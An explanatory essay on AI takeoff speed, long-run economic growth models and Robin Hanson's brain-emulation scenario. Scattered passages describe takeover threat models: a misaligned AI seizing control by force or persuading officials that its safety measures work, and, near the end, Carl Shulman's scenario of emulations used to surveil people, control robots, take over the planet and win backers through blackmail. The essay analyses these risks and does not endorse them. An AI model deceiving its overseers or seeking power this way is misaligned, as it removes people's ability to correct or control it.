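# How an AI takeoff might unfold: economic, political and technological dynamics, and Robin Hanson's brain-emulation scenario

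## What is an AI takeoff, and how is its speed measured?

An AI takeoff is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence goes from having a modest influence on the world to reshaping it. The idea is that if machines can design better machines, each improvement may help produce the next, and changes that would have taken people generations could come in years or less. Many people doubt this will happen. Among those who expect it, the longest-running argument is about speed, and much of that disagreement arises because they measure different quantities.

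Some people measure an AI takeoff by capability, or what AI systems can do. Others measure it by output, usually gross world product, the combined GDP of all countries. Others focus mainly on power: who can decide what happens next, and whether anyone else can still stop them. A laboratory could have a system that is better at engineering than any human while factories and tax offices carry on as before. A government could use that same system to gain lasting power over its rivals before anything unusual appeared in the national accounts.

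Tom Davidson, who built one of the main quantitative models of AI takeoff, separates a takeoff in capabilities from a takeoff in impact in his *Takeoff speeds report*. Impact may mean economic growth, military strength or some other effect outside the lab. A fast rise in capability makes a fast rise in impact more likely, but regulation and safety worries could keep advanced systems out of the economy for decades. In Davidson's extreme case, rules block nearly all economic use until a misaligned system (one pursuing goals its makers did not intend) takes control by force. Impact can also rise faster than capability, if firms adopt more advanced systems with less delay.

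### The machinery of a takeoff

Most accounts of takeoff involve a feedback loop, a process whose results change how fast it runs. The usual example is automated AI research, in which AI systems do some or all of the work of building better AI systems. If that loop runs very fast, people call the result an intelligence explosion. Investment can create another loop, in which AI generates profits, investors put the profits into more computer chips, and the chips run more AI. A loop may also slow down if each improvement is harder to find than the one before.

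AI's effect on workers depends on whether it substitutes for them or complements them. The same translation program can substitute for one translator, whose publisher uses it to replace her, and complement another by raising the value of her labour, say by letting her take on three times as many contracts at a good rate.

A bottleneck is a scarce input or slow task that limits the whole process however fast the rest becomes. Better architects do not help much if there are no bricks. Economists describe how strongly output responds to an input by its elasticity, the percentage change in output when that input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed. In Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, going from 100 billion to a trillion human-level AI systems might raise world output by much less than a factor of two, because buildings and machines have not multiplied along with them. Ten times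 the input for less than twice the output means an average elasticity below about 0.3. Even with an unlimited supply of machine thinking, output in his model rises only about fourfold until technology improves or the stock of physical capital grows. (AI might of course help with both, which is where much of the disagreement lies.)

An emulation is a kind of AI: software that reproduces a particular scanned human brain closely enough to behave like that person. It would substitute almost perfectly for that person at a desk job, and its owner could copy it. The most detailed takeoff scenario, by the economist Robin Hanson, is based on emulations. He suggests that their arrival could start a new growth mode, his term for a long period of roughly steady exponential growth, such as the farming or industrial era.

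### Definitions of speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definitions of takeoff speed in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He measures the time from when a machine reaches human-level intelligence to when it becomes radically superintelligent. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

This is a measure of capability, and its weakness is that nobody agrees on how to recognise either end of the interval. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who writes for the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls both terms slippery and prefers to look at physical technology. She imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar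 year. On the fast view, there is little to see for some months while software improves itself, and then centuries' worth of technology arrives within months, weeks or days. On the slow view, AI must also physically produce its own hardware to keep improving, so the change is more gradual and visible earlier, though it still makes the world unrecognisable within years. Sceptics expect research to go modestly faster, or merely to avoid stagnating. The speed of technological progress matters for power because, if a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons, the leader probably has a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for one group to gain lasting control over all others.

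In 2018, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that uses economic output instead. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. In a slow takeoff, an eight-year doubling should also come before a two-year doubling. Takeoff is fast if the one-year doubling comes without a four-year doubling before it.

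Doubling times are easier to judge when converted to yearly growth. If output doubles every *T* years, it grows by a factor of 2^(1/*T*) each year.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|
| 15 years | about 4.7% |
| 8 years | about 9% |
| 4 years | about 19% |
| 2 years | about 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |
| 1 month | about 4,096-fold |

The last row shows twelve consecutive doublings. Davidson estimates that the most recent doubling of world output, which ended in 2019, took 19 years, or growth of about 3.7% a year. At that pace, twelve doublings would take about 228 years. Christiano's "slow" takeoff therefore includes a period of growth about five times as fast as the recent norm, and a transition of a few years would count as moderate on Bostrom's scale. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander compares the situation to Everest, where every point is only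 slightly higher than the one next to it but skiing down would still be dangerous.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, led a historical check of the test's factor of four for the research group AI Impacts. The aim was to find out whether world output had ever doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. The check found two apparent cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. Records from those dates are thin, but a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would have no precedent in the last five thousand years.

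In a worked example from *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, AI is a perfect substitute for workers, so world output is human output plus AI output. Human output stays at 100 while AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100 to 300, which raises the total from 200 to 400. Four years before that doubling began, the total was about 101. It therefore almost doubled over those four years, and any ordinary growth in human output would close the gap, so takeoff is barely slow. But the yearly growth rates leading up to and including the one-year doubling are roughly 2%, 7%, 20%, 50% and 100%, and few people would notice anything in the first two years. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the total rises by only an eighth in the four years before it doubles in one, and takeoff is fast. On these assumptions, the dividing line between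 slow and fast takeoff is AI output tripling each year.

Davidson prefers to measure takeoff speed in years. His output measure is the time it takes annual growth in world output to rise from 5% to 20%, excluding any recovery from war or disaster. His capability measure is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that firms could profitably make the necessary changes within a year, and "automate" means that there are enough chips to replace everyone who does the task. Astral Codex Ten reports that he predicts the move from 20% to 100% will take about three years. He admits that the start and end points are fairly arbitrary and that most of his capability quantities cannot be straightforwardly measured today.

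### Can world output serve as the yardstick?

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, objects to using economic output to time takeoff. He cares instead about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. This is probably a drawn-out period rather than a single day. AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but perhaps through different capabilities, and each after its own delay. Using growth as a proxy for the loss of control therefore requires showing that the capabilities are closely related and the delays are similar.

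He lists many ways humans could lose control of AI before it speeds up the whole economy. One of the more persuasive arguments is about cost. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to do many jobs more cheaply than people do, whereas a single very clever system advising a political faction could be worth a million dollars a day. Political or military takeovers can also happen faster than factories can be built and filled, which takes years; Cortés conquered Mexico in two. The point of no return might also come without a conquest. A misaligned system might only have to help persuade officials that its safety measures worked and that people asking for more were paranoid, which many respected humans would already be saying. Other routes on the list don't require a scheming AI. For example, persuasion tools could damage public reasoning so badly that nobody can govern AI well.

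Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a precedent, though he grants that the analogy is far from perfect. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output was still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and growth did not really pick up until around 1850. A critic disputed this reading of the growth record in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. Scaled down to modern times, the critic wrote, the episode resembles American output doubling in 15 years and then again in seven, with an observer recognising a new era only at the end. On that reading, the change would have been visible in the figures, though late. The two sides were partly using different data, population for one and output for the other, and estimates for those centuries are too rough for either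 reading to be conclusive.

Instead of measuring output, Kokotajlo would call a takeoff slower the more it meets five conditions in the run-up to the point of no return: there are smaller failures to learn from, the AI systems in use are diverse, people are alarmed about the risk, progress is spread over many projects, and the world has already become strange. He describes a case in which this definition and Christiano's give opposite answers. A government requisitions the country's big computing centres and builds a human-level system that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The system is clever enough to neutralise its opponents quickly but much too expensive to transform the economy, so output later doubles in four years before it doubles in one. That takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition, even though the contest for control ended early.

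In a later note on his own essay, Kokotajlo reports that Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return, partly because AI products would have much shorter development cycles than past products. Firms could then deploy one version widely and affect the economy in the months or years before a much better version existed. Evidence about the length of these delays could eventually bear on this claim. In a comment on the same essay, however, Matthew Barnett pointed to economic research suggesting that general-purpose technologies such as steam and electricity can lower output at first, while firms pay to reorganise around them.

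Output also has the practical advantage that people already measure it. Kokotajlo accepts that his five conditions have no precise criteria, so two observers of the same year could disagree about whether takeoff was slow. A developer can tune a system to a benchmark, but a doubling of world production would be much harder to fake because it would have to appear in electricity use, shipping, tax receipts and the accounts of firms with no interest in AI. Davidson adds that output correlates with military power and technological progress. He expects growth to stay steady or slow down without advanced AI, so he would treat a sharp acceleration with no other visible cause as reasonable evidence of AI's impact.

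Output figures are also flawed because they depend on how statisticians weigh goods against each other. Suppose AI made half of a fixed basket of goods, by value, ten times cheaper and the price of the other half didn't change. The same money would then buy about 1.8 times as many baskets. If the first half became ten thousand times cheaper instead, the figure would still be only about 2, so the index would barely reflect a huge difference in what machines can do.

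Kokotajlo seems to be right that economic output is a poor warning sign. A government that waits for growth of 9% a year, roughly his threshold for a noticeable acceleration, may find that the important decisions have already been made. Output is more useful for testing claims about economic transformation, because people making them could otherwise redefine success later. Growth of 20% a year would be hard to explain without AI, but we could infer little from growth of 3% about what the laboratories have built or who controls it.

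### Why markets and institutions matter even if the cause is a breakthrough

Even a forecast in which a technical breakthrough causes the takeoff can depend on institutions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of the fast view, comes close to arguing that only the breakthrough is worth studying in his written debate with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). But he also expects world output to stay on trend until the world ends abruptly, in large part because he thinks regulation and slow adoption will keep weaker AI from changing the economy. He notes that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the wait is "bureaucratic time".

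Christiano answers that his measure already includes such obstacles. When he talks about AI making research twice as productive, he means that overall output doubles with real bottlenecks in place, and he would have been wrong if human gatekeepers came to dominate the process. But he thinks a very sudden takeoff is likely if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or are unable to, for reasons unrelated to its capabilities, and then one day become willing. The same technical progress could therefore produce a gradual takeoff in one society and an abrupt one in another, depending on when each starts using AI for AI research.

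Institutions also affect who gains. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, rival superpowers keep most of the best AI research off the market, so output stays flat while the balance of power may be shifting unnoticed. Davidson expects a faster takeoff to leave less time for progress to spread, so fewer groups would matter. The research organisation Forethought warns in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that decisions would have to be made far faster than human institutions are built to make them, with little room for long deliberation or trial and error. It argues that some remedies, such as agreements to share power after human-level AI arrives, are feasible only if people work on them before the explosion starts.

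## What does the long history of economic growth suggest about a next jump?

The case for expecting a takeoff in output can start from economic history rather than AI. Growth in world output has sped up enormously at least twice, around the start of farming and again around the start of industry. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Hanson treats two million years of economic history as a short series of growth modes and asks what another speed-up of the same kind would look like.

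### Fitting two million years of output

There are no economic records from the Stone Age, so the economic historian Brad De Long estimated output from population. For most of history people lived close to subsistence, so population is a fair guide to total output. Hanson replaced the oldest of De Long's estimates with newer population figures and ended up with 54 data points.

He then fitted a sum of exponentials. Picture an economy with several sectors, each doubling at its own fixed pace:

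output = A₁ × 2^(t/T₁) + A₂ × 2^(t/T₂) + …

Here *t* is time, each *A* is a sector's starting size and each *T* is its doubling time. A sector that starts tiny but doubles quickly makes no visible difference for a long time. Once it overtakes the rest, the whole economy grows at about that sector's rate. The best fit has four terms, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years, and its average error is 1.8%. Three of these terms seem to correspond to foraging, farming and industry. Hanson has trouble interpreting the 58-year term, which seems to be needed only because the transition from farming to industry was too gradual for a simple sum of exponentials to fit.

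His preferred version lets each transition be sharp or gradual. It combines an old sector *x* and a new sector *y* as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), which is the plain sum when *a* = 1. When *a* is large, output switches almost at once to the faster sector, and when *a* is close to zero, the two blend over a long time. This version needs only three growth modes, with doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. The fit gives *a* = 2.4 for the start of farming, which makes sense if farmers and hunters competed for the same land. For industry *a* is only 0.094, which suggests that industry complemented farming more than it replaced it. The 6.3 years is shorter than the 15 years Hanson usually quotes because in this version the industrial transition is still under way, so the growth rate should keep rising.

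The series that people usually repeat comes from Hanson's 2008 article, IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, which uses the 15-year figure for industry. With the paper's more exact figures for the older eras, it looks like this:

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 225,000 years | |
| Farming | about 910 years | about 250-fold |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60-fold |

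### From past speed-ups to a forecast

A 60-fold speed-up would cut a 15-year doubling time to about 91 days, and a 250-fold speed-up would cut it to about 22 days. But in the 2008 article, Hanson puts the new doubling time at "somewhere from a week to a month".

He doesn't show his working there, but his 2004 essay, which Hal Finney (2004) reposted to a mailing list, probably explains the gap. Hanson writes there that industry's "real" doubling time is about six years, and that the economy is still slowly approaching it. Starting from 6.3 years, the same two speed-ups give about 9 and 38 days, or roughly a week to a month. But this calculation mixes two versions of the model, because the 60-fold figure assumes that industry doubles every 15 years. If it doubles every 6.3 years, industry is about 144 times as fast as farming, and the slow end of the forecast becomes 16 days. In the 2004 essay,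 Hanson mostly uses the six-year version and forecasts 7 to 16 days.

The six-year version fits recent growth poorly. It has the new sector catching up with the old around 2020, by which time output should have been doubling about every 12.5 years, but Davidson's figure for the last doubling is 19 years. So 22 to 91 days is the fairer reading of Hanson's series, though it depends on which eras we count. If the awkward 58-year term was an era of its own, the last two speed-ups were only about 15-fold and 4-fold, and the next doubling time could be one year or four.

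Hanson's forecasts of the next doubling time have varied for this reason. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, gave a range of one month to four years. The revised paper's preferred version gave 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, although in the abstract of the final text Hanson claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time in days. In a more recent passage, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expects the economy to double "every few months or faster" after a transition of roughly a decade, some time in the next few centuries.

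Hanson has been more consistent about how abrupt the change would be. Each earlier transition took less time than the economy had needed to double in the preceding era. The switch to farming took a few millennia, whereas the forager economy had taken about 225,000 years to double. The switch to industry took a few centuries. In IEEE Spectrum, he expects that if the next transition is as gradual as the industrial one, output will be doubling yearly within three years of the first noticeable departure from trend. Within two more years, it might grow a million-fold. A transition like the one to farming would be even more sudden.

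The 2004 essay gives an illustrative path in which world output grows by 6% in both 2039 and 2040. Growth rises in 2041, but by no more than a normal fluctuation. It then reaches 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044, 150% in 2045 and 500% in 2046. Output almost doubles over the four years from 2041 to 2044, and 2045 is the first year in which it more than doubles, so by Christiano's test this takeoff would be very close to the line between slow and fast. Hanson worries that people who live on wages and wait to see the transition before believing in it would have no time to arrange another income.

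The date of the next jump is much less certain than its speed. Hanson estimated in 2008 that output had doubled about nine times under foraging, seven times under farming and ten times so far under industry. The next transition would be overdue if industry followed the pattern of the first two eras. He also considers an earlier era, before humans appeared, when the largest animal brains doubled in size 16 times. If industry lasts for that many doublings, the next transition would come around 2075.

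### Kremer's smooth acceleration

The economist Michael Kremer offered a rival reading in 1993, in which there are no separate eras. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) explains his model and builds on it. In the model, a larger population produces more ideas, and each idea benefits more people, because everyone can use an invention such as the plough once somebody has invented it. Better ideas raise output. Near subsistence, higher output mostly means that more people survive rather than that everyone gets richer, and the larger population then has more ideas.

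The growth rate therefore rises with the size of the population. In symbols, the growth rate of *y* is *s* × *y*^*B*, where *y* is population (or output, in later work), *s* is a constant and *B* measures the strength of the feedback. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential. If *B* is positive, each doubling takes only 1/2^*B* as long as the last. For example, if *B* = 1 and the first doubling takes 40 years, the next ones take 20, 10, 5 and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into 80 years. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. Kremer estimated *B* at about 1.22 from a million years of population data ending in 1960.

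Nobody expects infinite output, and a similar forecast for population has already gone wrong. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population and found that it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Population growth has since slowed to about 1% a year. Kremer's feedback loop suggests this may be because people stopped turning extra income into extra children. Davidson argues in Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* that machines able to do people's work might restore the loop.

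The two readings imply different things about warning signs. On Hanson's reading, we can learn almost nothing from a century of steady growth about whether a jump is ten years away. On Kremer's, the growth rate should rise gradually as long as the feedback works, so a long period without a rise means that something has interrupted the feedback.

The best hyperbola Hanson could find had an average error of 10%, compared with 1.8% for his four exponentials, and it went to infinity in 2004. But the comparison favors the exponentials, because each of his two exponential models has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has three.

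Roodman adds random shocks to the smooth model so that it can better fit history. In his version, a plague could delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. Using output back to 10,000 BC, he estimates *B* at 0.55, which means that each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. Most of the data fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions, and on a suitable graph the farming and industrial revolutions are only small deviations from a straight line. Output in the model also becomes infinite, in a median year of 2047. Roodman accepts that this conflicts with physics, but he takes it as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. On his reading, it could speed up greatly, most plausibly through AI, or collapse if growth destroys something it depends on.

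Other fits have the same general shape as Roodman's, but the date at which they reach infinity is unreliable. Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, put it at 2052, give or take ten years. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds feedback about as strong as Roodman's. But when it extrapolates from growth between the years 0 and 500, output becomes infinite between 1700 and 2000, and the data from 1300 to 1950 give a date in the later twentieth century.

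World growth was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003, the best-measured stretch of history, which favours Hanson's view because hyperbolic growth would have sped up steeply over that period. Roodman replies that economists don't have a good explanation for steady growth either. Their standard models produce it only when economists assume that some input grows at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. Population is the natural candidate, but American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in output per person averaged about 1.7%. Writing for Coefficient Giving, he adds that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and that nobody can be sure this one is different.

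### How much can two transitions support?

Hanson's forecast is based on only two past speed-ups in growth, or three if we count the brain-growth era, which belongs only if the size of the largest animal brain is comparable with economic output. The forecast also depends heavily on which cases are chosen. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky describes a critic who grouped belief in a coming singularity with other beliefs in a coming new world and put their success rate at zero. Hanson compared the singularity with past growth transitions and got a very different answer. Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis", and we can't determine from the historical data which class is right.

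The ancient figures are also weak. For the period before 10,000 BC, Hanson uses two population estimates: about ten thousand people two million years ago, and about half a million at a date he sets at 750,000 BC. The genetic study behind them could not reject steady exponential growth, but it did not show that such growth occurred. In Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson calls the data on foragers and early farmers "pretty poor". Weak early data also undermine the smooth reading, which requires growth to have risen with scale in those same centuries. Ben Garfinkel disputes that reading, mainly on empirical grounds, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky treats it as undisputed that the modern phase is much shorter and faster than what came before, and thinks either continuous acceleration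 or a new growth mode could explain that.

Hanson has looked for ways to test his models. Using only data up to 1900, his four exponentials predict that output would grow 35-fold over the following century, and it actually grew 37-fold. The match is impressive, but the growth era it continues had already begun by 1900. With the same data, his preferred model predicts only 22-fold growth because it places the industrial transition about forty years too late.

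He also predicted that growth sped up smoothly from about 100,000 to 5,000 years ago, with no separate revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. Archaeologists have since found stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than expected, and signs of village life in Jordan from 20,000 years ago. These finds count against a sudden revolution, but Kremer's model also predicts gradual change.

The largest gap is the mechanism, and Hanson admits in the 2004 essay that nobody knows exactly what changed growth rates before. His best guess is that each mode needs a minimum scale, so farming was impossible until foragers were dense enough, and industry until there were enough farmers. That would explain why earlier economies didn't grow faster, but we still wouldn't know what the next threshold is or how much faster growth would be beyond it. Without knowing the cause, I think the record is decent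 evidence that growth can change by a large factor, but poor evidence of how large the next change would be.

### Could output ever double in a year?

Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan thinks the forecast is absurd. In June 2016 he wrote on Econlib that the world economy will never double in a year, let alone a month, because there are too many political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks. In his original review, he suggests that zoning alone could prevent it. He gives emulations a 1% chance of arriving within a century, and if they do arrive, he thinks one in a million is a generous probability for monthly doubling.

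In *Caplan on Age of Em* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that a forager could have used the same argument to rule out farming, and a farmer could have used it to rule out industry. Obstacles probably did delay both, but people eventually overcame them. He also asks whether everyone would keep the obstacles in place when removing them might let one city or nation dominate the world. Caplan responds, also on Econlib, that faster growth means overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks". He accuses Hanson of mechanically applying growth theory to a situation it was never designed for, and predicts that at least 95% of empirical growth economists would agree with him.

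Hanson had earlier made much the same argument as Caplan. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) points out that production needs land, energy, skilled workers, legal judgments and regulatory approval, any of which can become a bottleneck. Even nearly free electricity generation would do little at first, because most of the price of electricity goes on transporting it. The paper concludes that any single technology was unlikely to produce very fast growth quickly. When Finney reposted the 2004 essay, he asked how Hanson could reconcile the two positions. The essay contains a partial answer. Human labour takes about 70% of world income and goes into nearly everything, so a machine that could replace it would relieve far more than one bottleneck, though not all of them.

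Caplan is right that yearly doubling would be extraordinary, since China's economy at its fastest took six or seven years to double. But a long list of obstacles doesn't show that it will never happen, because obstacles in most places don't stop growth in one place from raising the world total. A region with 1% of world output that doubled every year would out-produce everyone else combined within about seven years. It would soon need more ore, machinery and power than the rest of the world could sell it, though, and would have to expand those industries at the same pace. In a comment under Caplan's June post, Yudkowsky asks which part of the infrastructure no amount of technological progress could double in a year. Caplan's list of bottlenecks doesn't include a physical process with a known minimum time, but Hanson's growth modes don't rule one out.

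## How does Hanson think a takeoff through brain emulation would happen?

Hanson's theory of growth modes doesn't specify what would cause the next jump. His favourite candidate is brain emulation, and he described how it might arrive in a November 2008 blog post, "Emulations Go Foom". The post was part of a long argument with Yudkowsky about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind, which they called "foom". Hanson chose emulations because he understood them better than other kinds of AI, and he wanted to know whether the first project to succeed would end up ruling the world. He thought it would not, but Carl Shulman, a researcher with ties to Yudkowsky's institute, thought it easily could and posted a rival scenario the same day. The posts and the main comments appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

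### From a long shot to a new growth mode

Hanson argues that an emulation is of little direct use if it costs more to run than any human earns, after adjusting for speed (one that thinks twice as fast can cost twice as much). But exclusive rights to an emulation cheaper than most human workers would be worth many trillions of dollars, so funding a project with a 1% chance of success might benefit society even if it cost a trillion dollars. Hanson doesn't expect anyone to fund such a project, because investors would keep only a small part of the benefit, and because so many clever-sounding people make crazy claims that nobody in control of a trillion dollars would believe this one.

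Hanson expects dozens of groups to try once a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars. At that price, each success would cost about $100 billion on average, which is still small compared with the payoff. Three dozen independent projects with a 1% chance each would have about a 30% chance of producing at least one success, so every project in the first wave would probably fail. Hanson expects most projects to collapse within a decade, because few investors tolerate losses for longer, and later projects to learn from their failures.

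In Hanson's scenario, one project eventually makes an emulation that is clearly sane and cooperative. Because the project has spent whatever it could afford on fidelity, the emulation may be far too expensive to employ. News of the success attracts a lot of investment. Hanson can't think of many different ways to emulate a brain, so rivals wouldn't need to start again with new equipment, and he doubts the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

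The leader's main task is then to cut costs. Its engineers simplify part of the simulation, check whether the emulated person is still sane, and keep the change if so. Hanson expects them to cut costs by several factors of ten fairly easily, after which savings become hard to find. A few key insights would bring large savings, but most of the reduction would come from many small improvements.

Sales begin when an emulation costs much less than the wages of some profession whose members are available to scan. Selling makes leaks more likely, but the revenue would be very hard to resist. Customers might take months or years to switch, because regulators would have to approve the product, sellers would have to learn how to market it, and firms would have to reorganise around it. The first project to make an emulation may not be the first to sell one, and the first to sell may not be the first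 to reach the much lower costs that bring in most of the revenue.

At this point the emulations help to produce more emulations. Their owners give the fastest ones priority work, such as improving emulation software and computer chips, and factories can build hardware for as many emulations as anyone wants. Growth in world output speeds up and then settles into a new mode. Hanson doesn't expect growth to keep accelerating indefinitely, because people find the easy improvements first. But within a few years, the economy might move into a still faster mode or reach the ultimate limits to growth.

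### Why Hanson expects rivals to keep up

In posts from earlier that month, Hanson imagines a company called UberTool, which uses its own tools to build better tools and keeps them secret until it can take over most industries. The closest real case he knows is Douglas Engelbart, whose team developed the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in the 1960s, partly to make itself better at building tools. Engelbart saw what computers would be good for long before almost anyone else, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson explains this by arguing that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. If cheap emulation also depends on many small insights, a secretive project would have to find them on its own, while its rivals could share theirs.

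Hanson also lists fifteen conditions that affect how far the best competitor in a market pulls ahead. Leads tend to be small when rivals can learn what the leader is doing, build to shared standards and depend on one another for supplies. They tend to be large when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when winning one round brings the resources to win the next. He thinks humans got so far ahead of chimpanzees because chimpanzees could not acquire the relevant improvements. Farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads because their neighbours could imitate them.

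Inequality could still be enormous. Hanson accepts that the leading project might make trillions of dollars more than its rivals, and that one nation might dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution. In a later talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) estimates that the richest individual in an emulation economy would own about 3% of the world's wealth, compared with 0.02% when he gave the talk.

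In the same talk, Hanson predicts that emulations would be obsessed with mind theft, because a thief could use a copy of someone's mind to compete with the original. This is another reason to expect leaks, since anyone who stole the file would get a trained worker along with the design. But Yudkowsky points out that many software companies sell a service without ever releasing the code.

Hanson has no data for his estimate of a one-year lead, which rests on his judgement of how many ways there are to emulate a brain. That lead would give emulated engineers running at a thousand times human speed a thousand years of working time. Whether the leader could afford to run them that fast depends on how good computers are when the first emulation works.

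### Scanning, cell models and computers

Emulating a brain requires a way to scan it in fine spatial and chemical detail, a model of each type of brain cell that describes how incoming signals change the cell's state and produce outgoing signals, and a very large, fast, parallel computer. Engineers would fit the models to the scanned cells, connect them as they were connected in the original brain, and run the result on the computer.

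The notes for *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, repeat his point that the order in which these technologies arrive affects how much warning people get. If enough computing power arrives last, scientists can emulate small animals for years before anyone can afford to emulate a human. Hanson's 2008 story seems to assume this order, because his first emulation is expensive and the price of emulations then falls towards human wages.

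James Miller, an economist who joined the debate, estimates that a group with $300 million could use about $3 billion worth of hardware by renting computers at off-peak times, if it needed only a thousand hours to prove that its emulation worked. Even on that hardware, the emulation might think at only a tenth of human speed. But everyone would know that computers were getting cheaper, so their expectations would change the world years before emulations did much work.

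If the cell models arrive last, however, computers will have kept improving while neuroscientists were stuck, and the first project to succeed could immediately run many emulations, or very fast ones. Researchers call this surplus of computing power a hardware overhang. Suppose computing halves in price every two years and the cell models arrive 20 years after the hardware is good enough. The money needed to run one emulation at the start of those 20 years would pay for 1,024 at the end.

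*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) develops this argument for AI in general. Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher who has studied the feasibility of emulation, explains it in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If the software is easy to develop, human-level AI arrives as soon as somebody can afford the hardware, and the supply of new hardware then limits how fast its capability grows. If the software is hard to develop, AI arrives later and its capability grows much more suddenly. Sandberg adds that emulation could also advance this suddenly if neuroscience is what delays it.

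With a large overhang, the first sane emulation would already be cheaper than a human worker. This would skip the middle stage of Hanson's scenario, when prototypes are still expensive and rivals could hear the news and raise money. Rivals might still be only a year behind, but the leader would have a large emulated workforce during that year.

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tries to estimate how likely each order is. He generates 100,000 possible futures by randomly drawing how much detail an emulation needs, how fast computing improves, how much a project can spend, and how long the scanning and neuroscience take. For each future, he records which technology arrives last and how many emulations could then be run for a million dollars. He thinks an emulation starts to compete with a person when it costs about that much.

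| Last to arrive | Share of futures | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 56% | Long warning from animal emulations; a million dollars buys one emulation at most |
| Cell models | 35% | Possible sudden breakthrough after years without visible progress; a large overhang is possible |
| Scanning | 8% | Projects may copy very few people many times; a large overhang is possible |

When computing isn't the last to arrive, a million dollars most often runs fewer than a thousand emulations, but in the most extreme quarter of cases it runs billions. Sandberg doubts that such extremes deserve much weight. He also says the percentages depend heavily on the model. In his appendix, using an older set of data on computing power makes computing last in only 32% of cases and the cell models last in 51%. Most of the model's other inputs are his own guesses.

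Sandberg's 2014 model complicates the earlier argument that an early arrival would be gentle and a late one sudden. In the model, emulation tends to arrive earlier when scanning or neuroscience is the last requirement to be met than when computing power is, partly because Sandberg assumes that serious scanning work begins within 30 years. Still, an early emulation could come with a large overhang if brains turn out to be easier to simulate than expected.

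A participant in the reading group gives a separate reason to expect a jump. Most technologies improve gradually, the participant argues, because people design them a piece at a time. Emulation is more like stealing a finished technology from a locked room, where a slightly better lockpick might get you nothing or everything inside. Another participant replies that there is a continuum between copying a brain and learning principles from it, so partial success could also be useful.

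### Shulman's state project

Hanson rules out a takeover only if there is no strong world government or powerful cartel. Shulman replies that copying people would make it extraordinarily easy to create a cartel. He imagines a country with a large share of the world's computers that develops emulation in a programme like the Manhattan Project. The country scans only a few people, chosen for their intelligence, expertise and loyalty. Officials then test the emulations' loyalty exhaustively. They can examine the digital brains directly and run copies until they break.

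The state fills its server farms with copies of the people who pass. Some copies operate military robots and watch the human population, which protects the government from rebellion. Foreign powers still could not attack without risking nuclear war. Other copies improve emulation while running a thousand or a million times faster than a human. Shulman thinks that with billions of person-years of skilled labour, they could build new infrastructure within days and extend the state's control to the rest of the planet.

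The state prevents its emulations from changing sides by regularly replacing them with earlier saved copies. When it wants them to learn something new, the earlier versions check how the learning has affected their successors' values.

Shulman thinks a government would seize any private firm that got this far, but he describes how a firm might proceed if left alone. It could use fast emulations to make music, games and books, sell them through an existing company without saying who made them, and spend the proceeds on more computing power. Or it could anonymously approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives who control server farms, and win them over with promises, arguments or blackmail.

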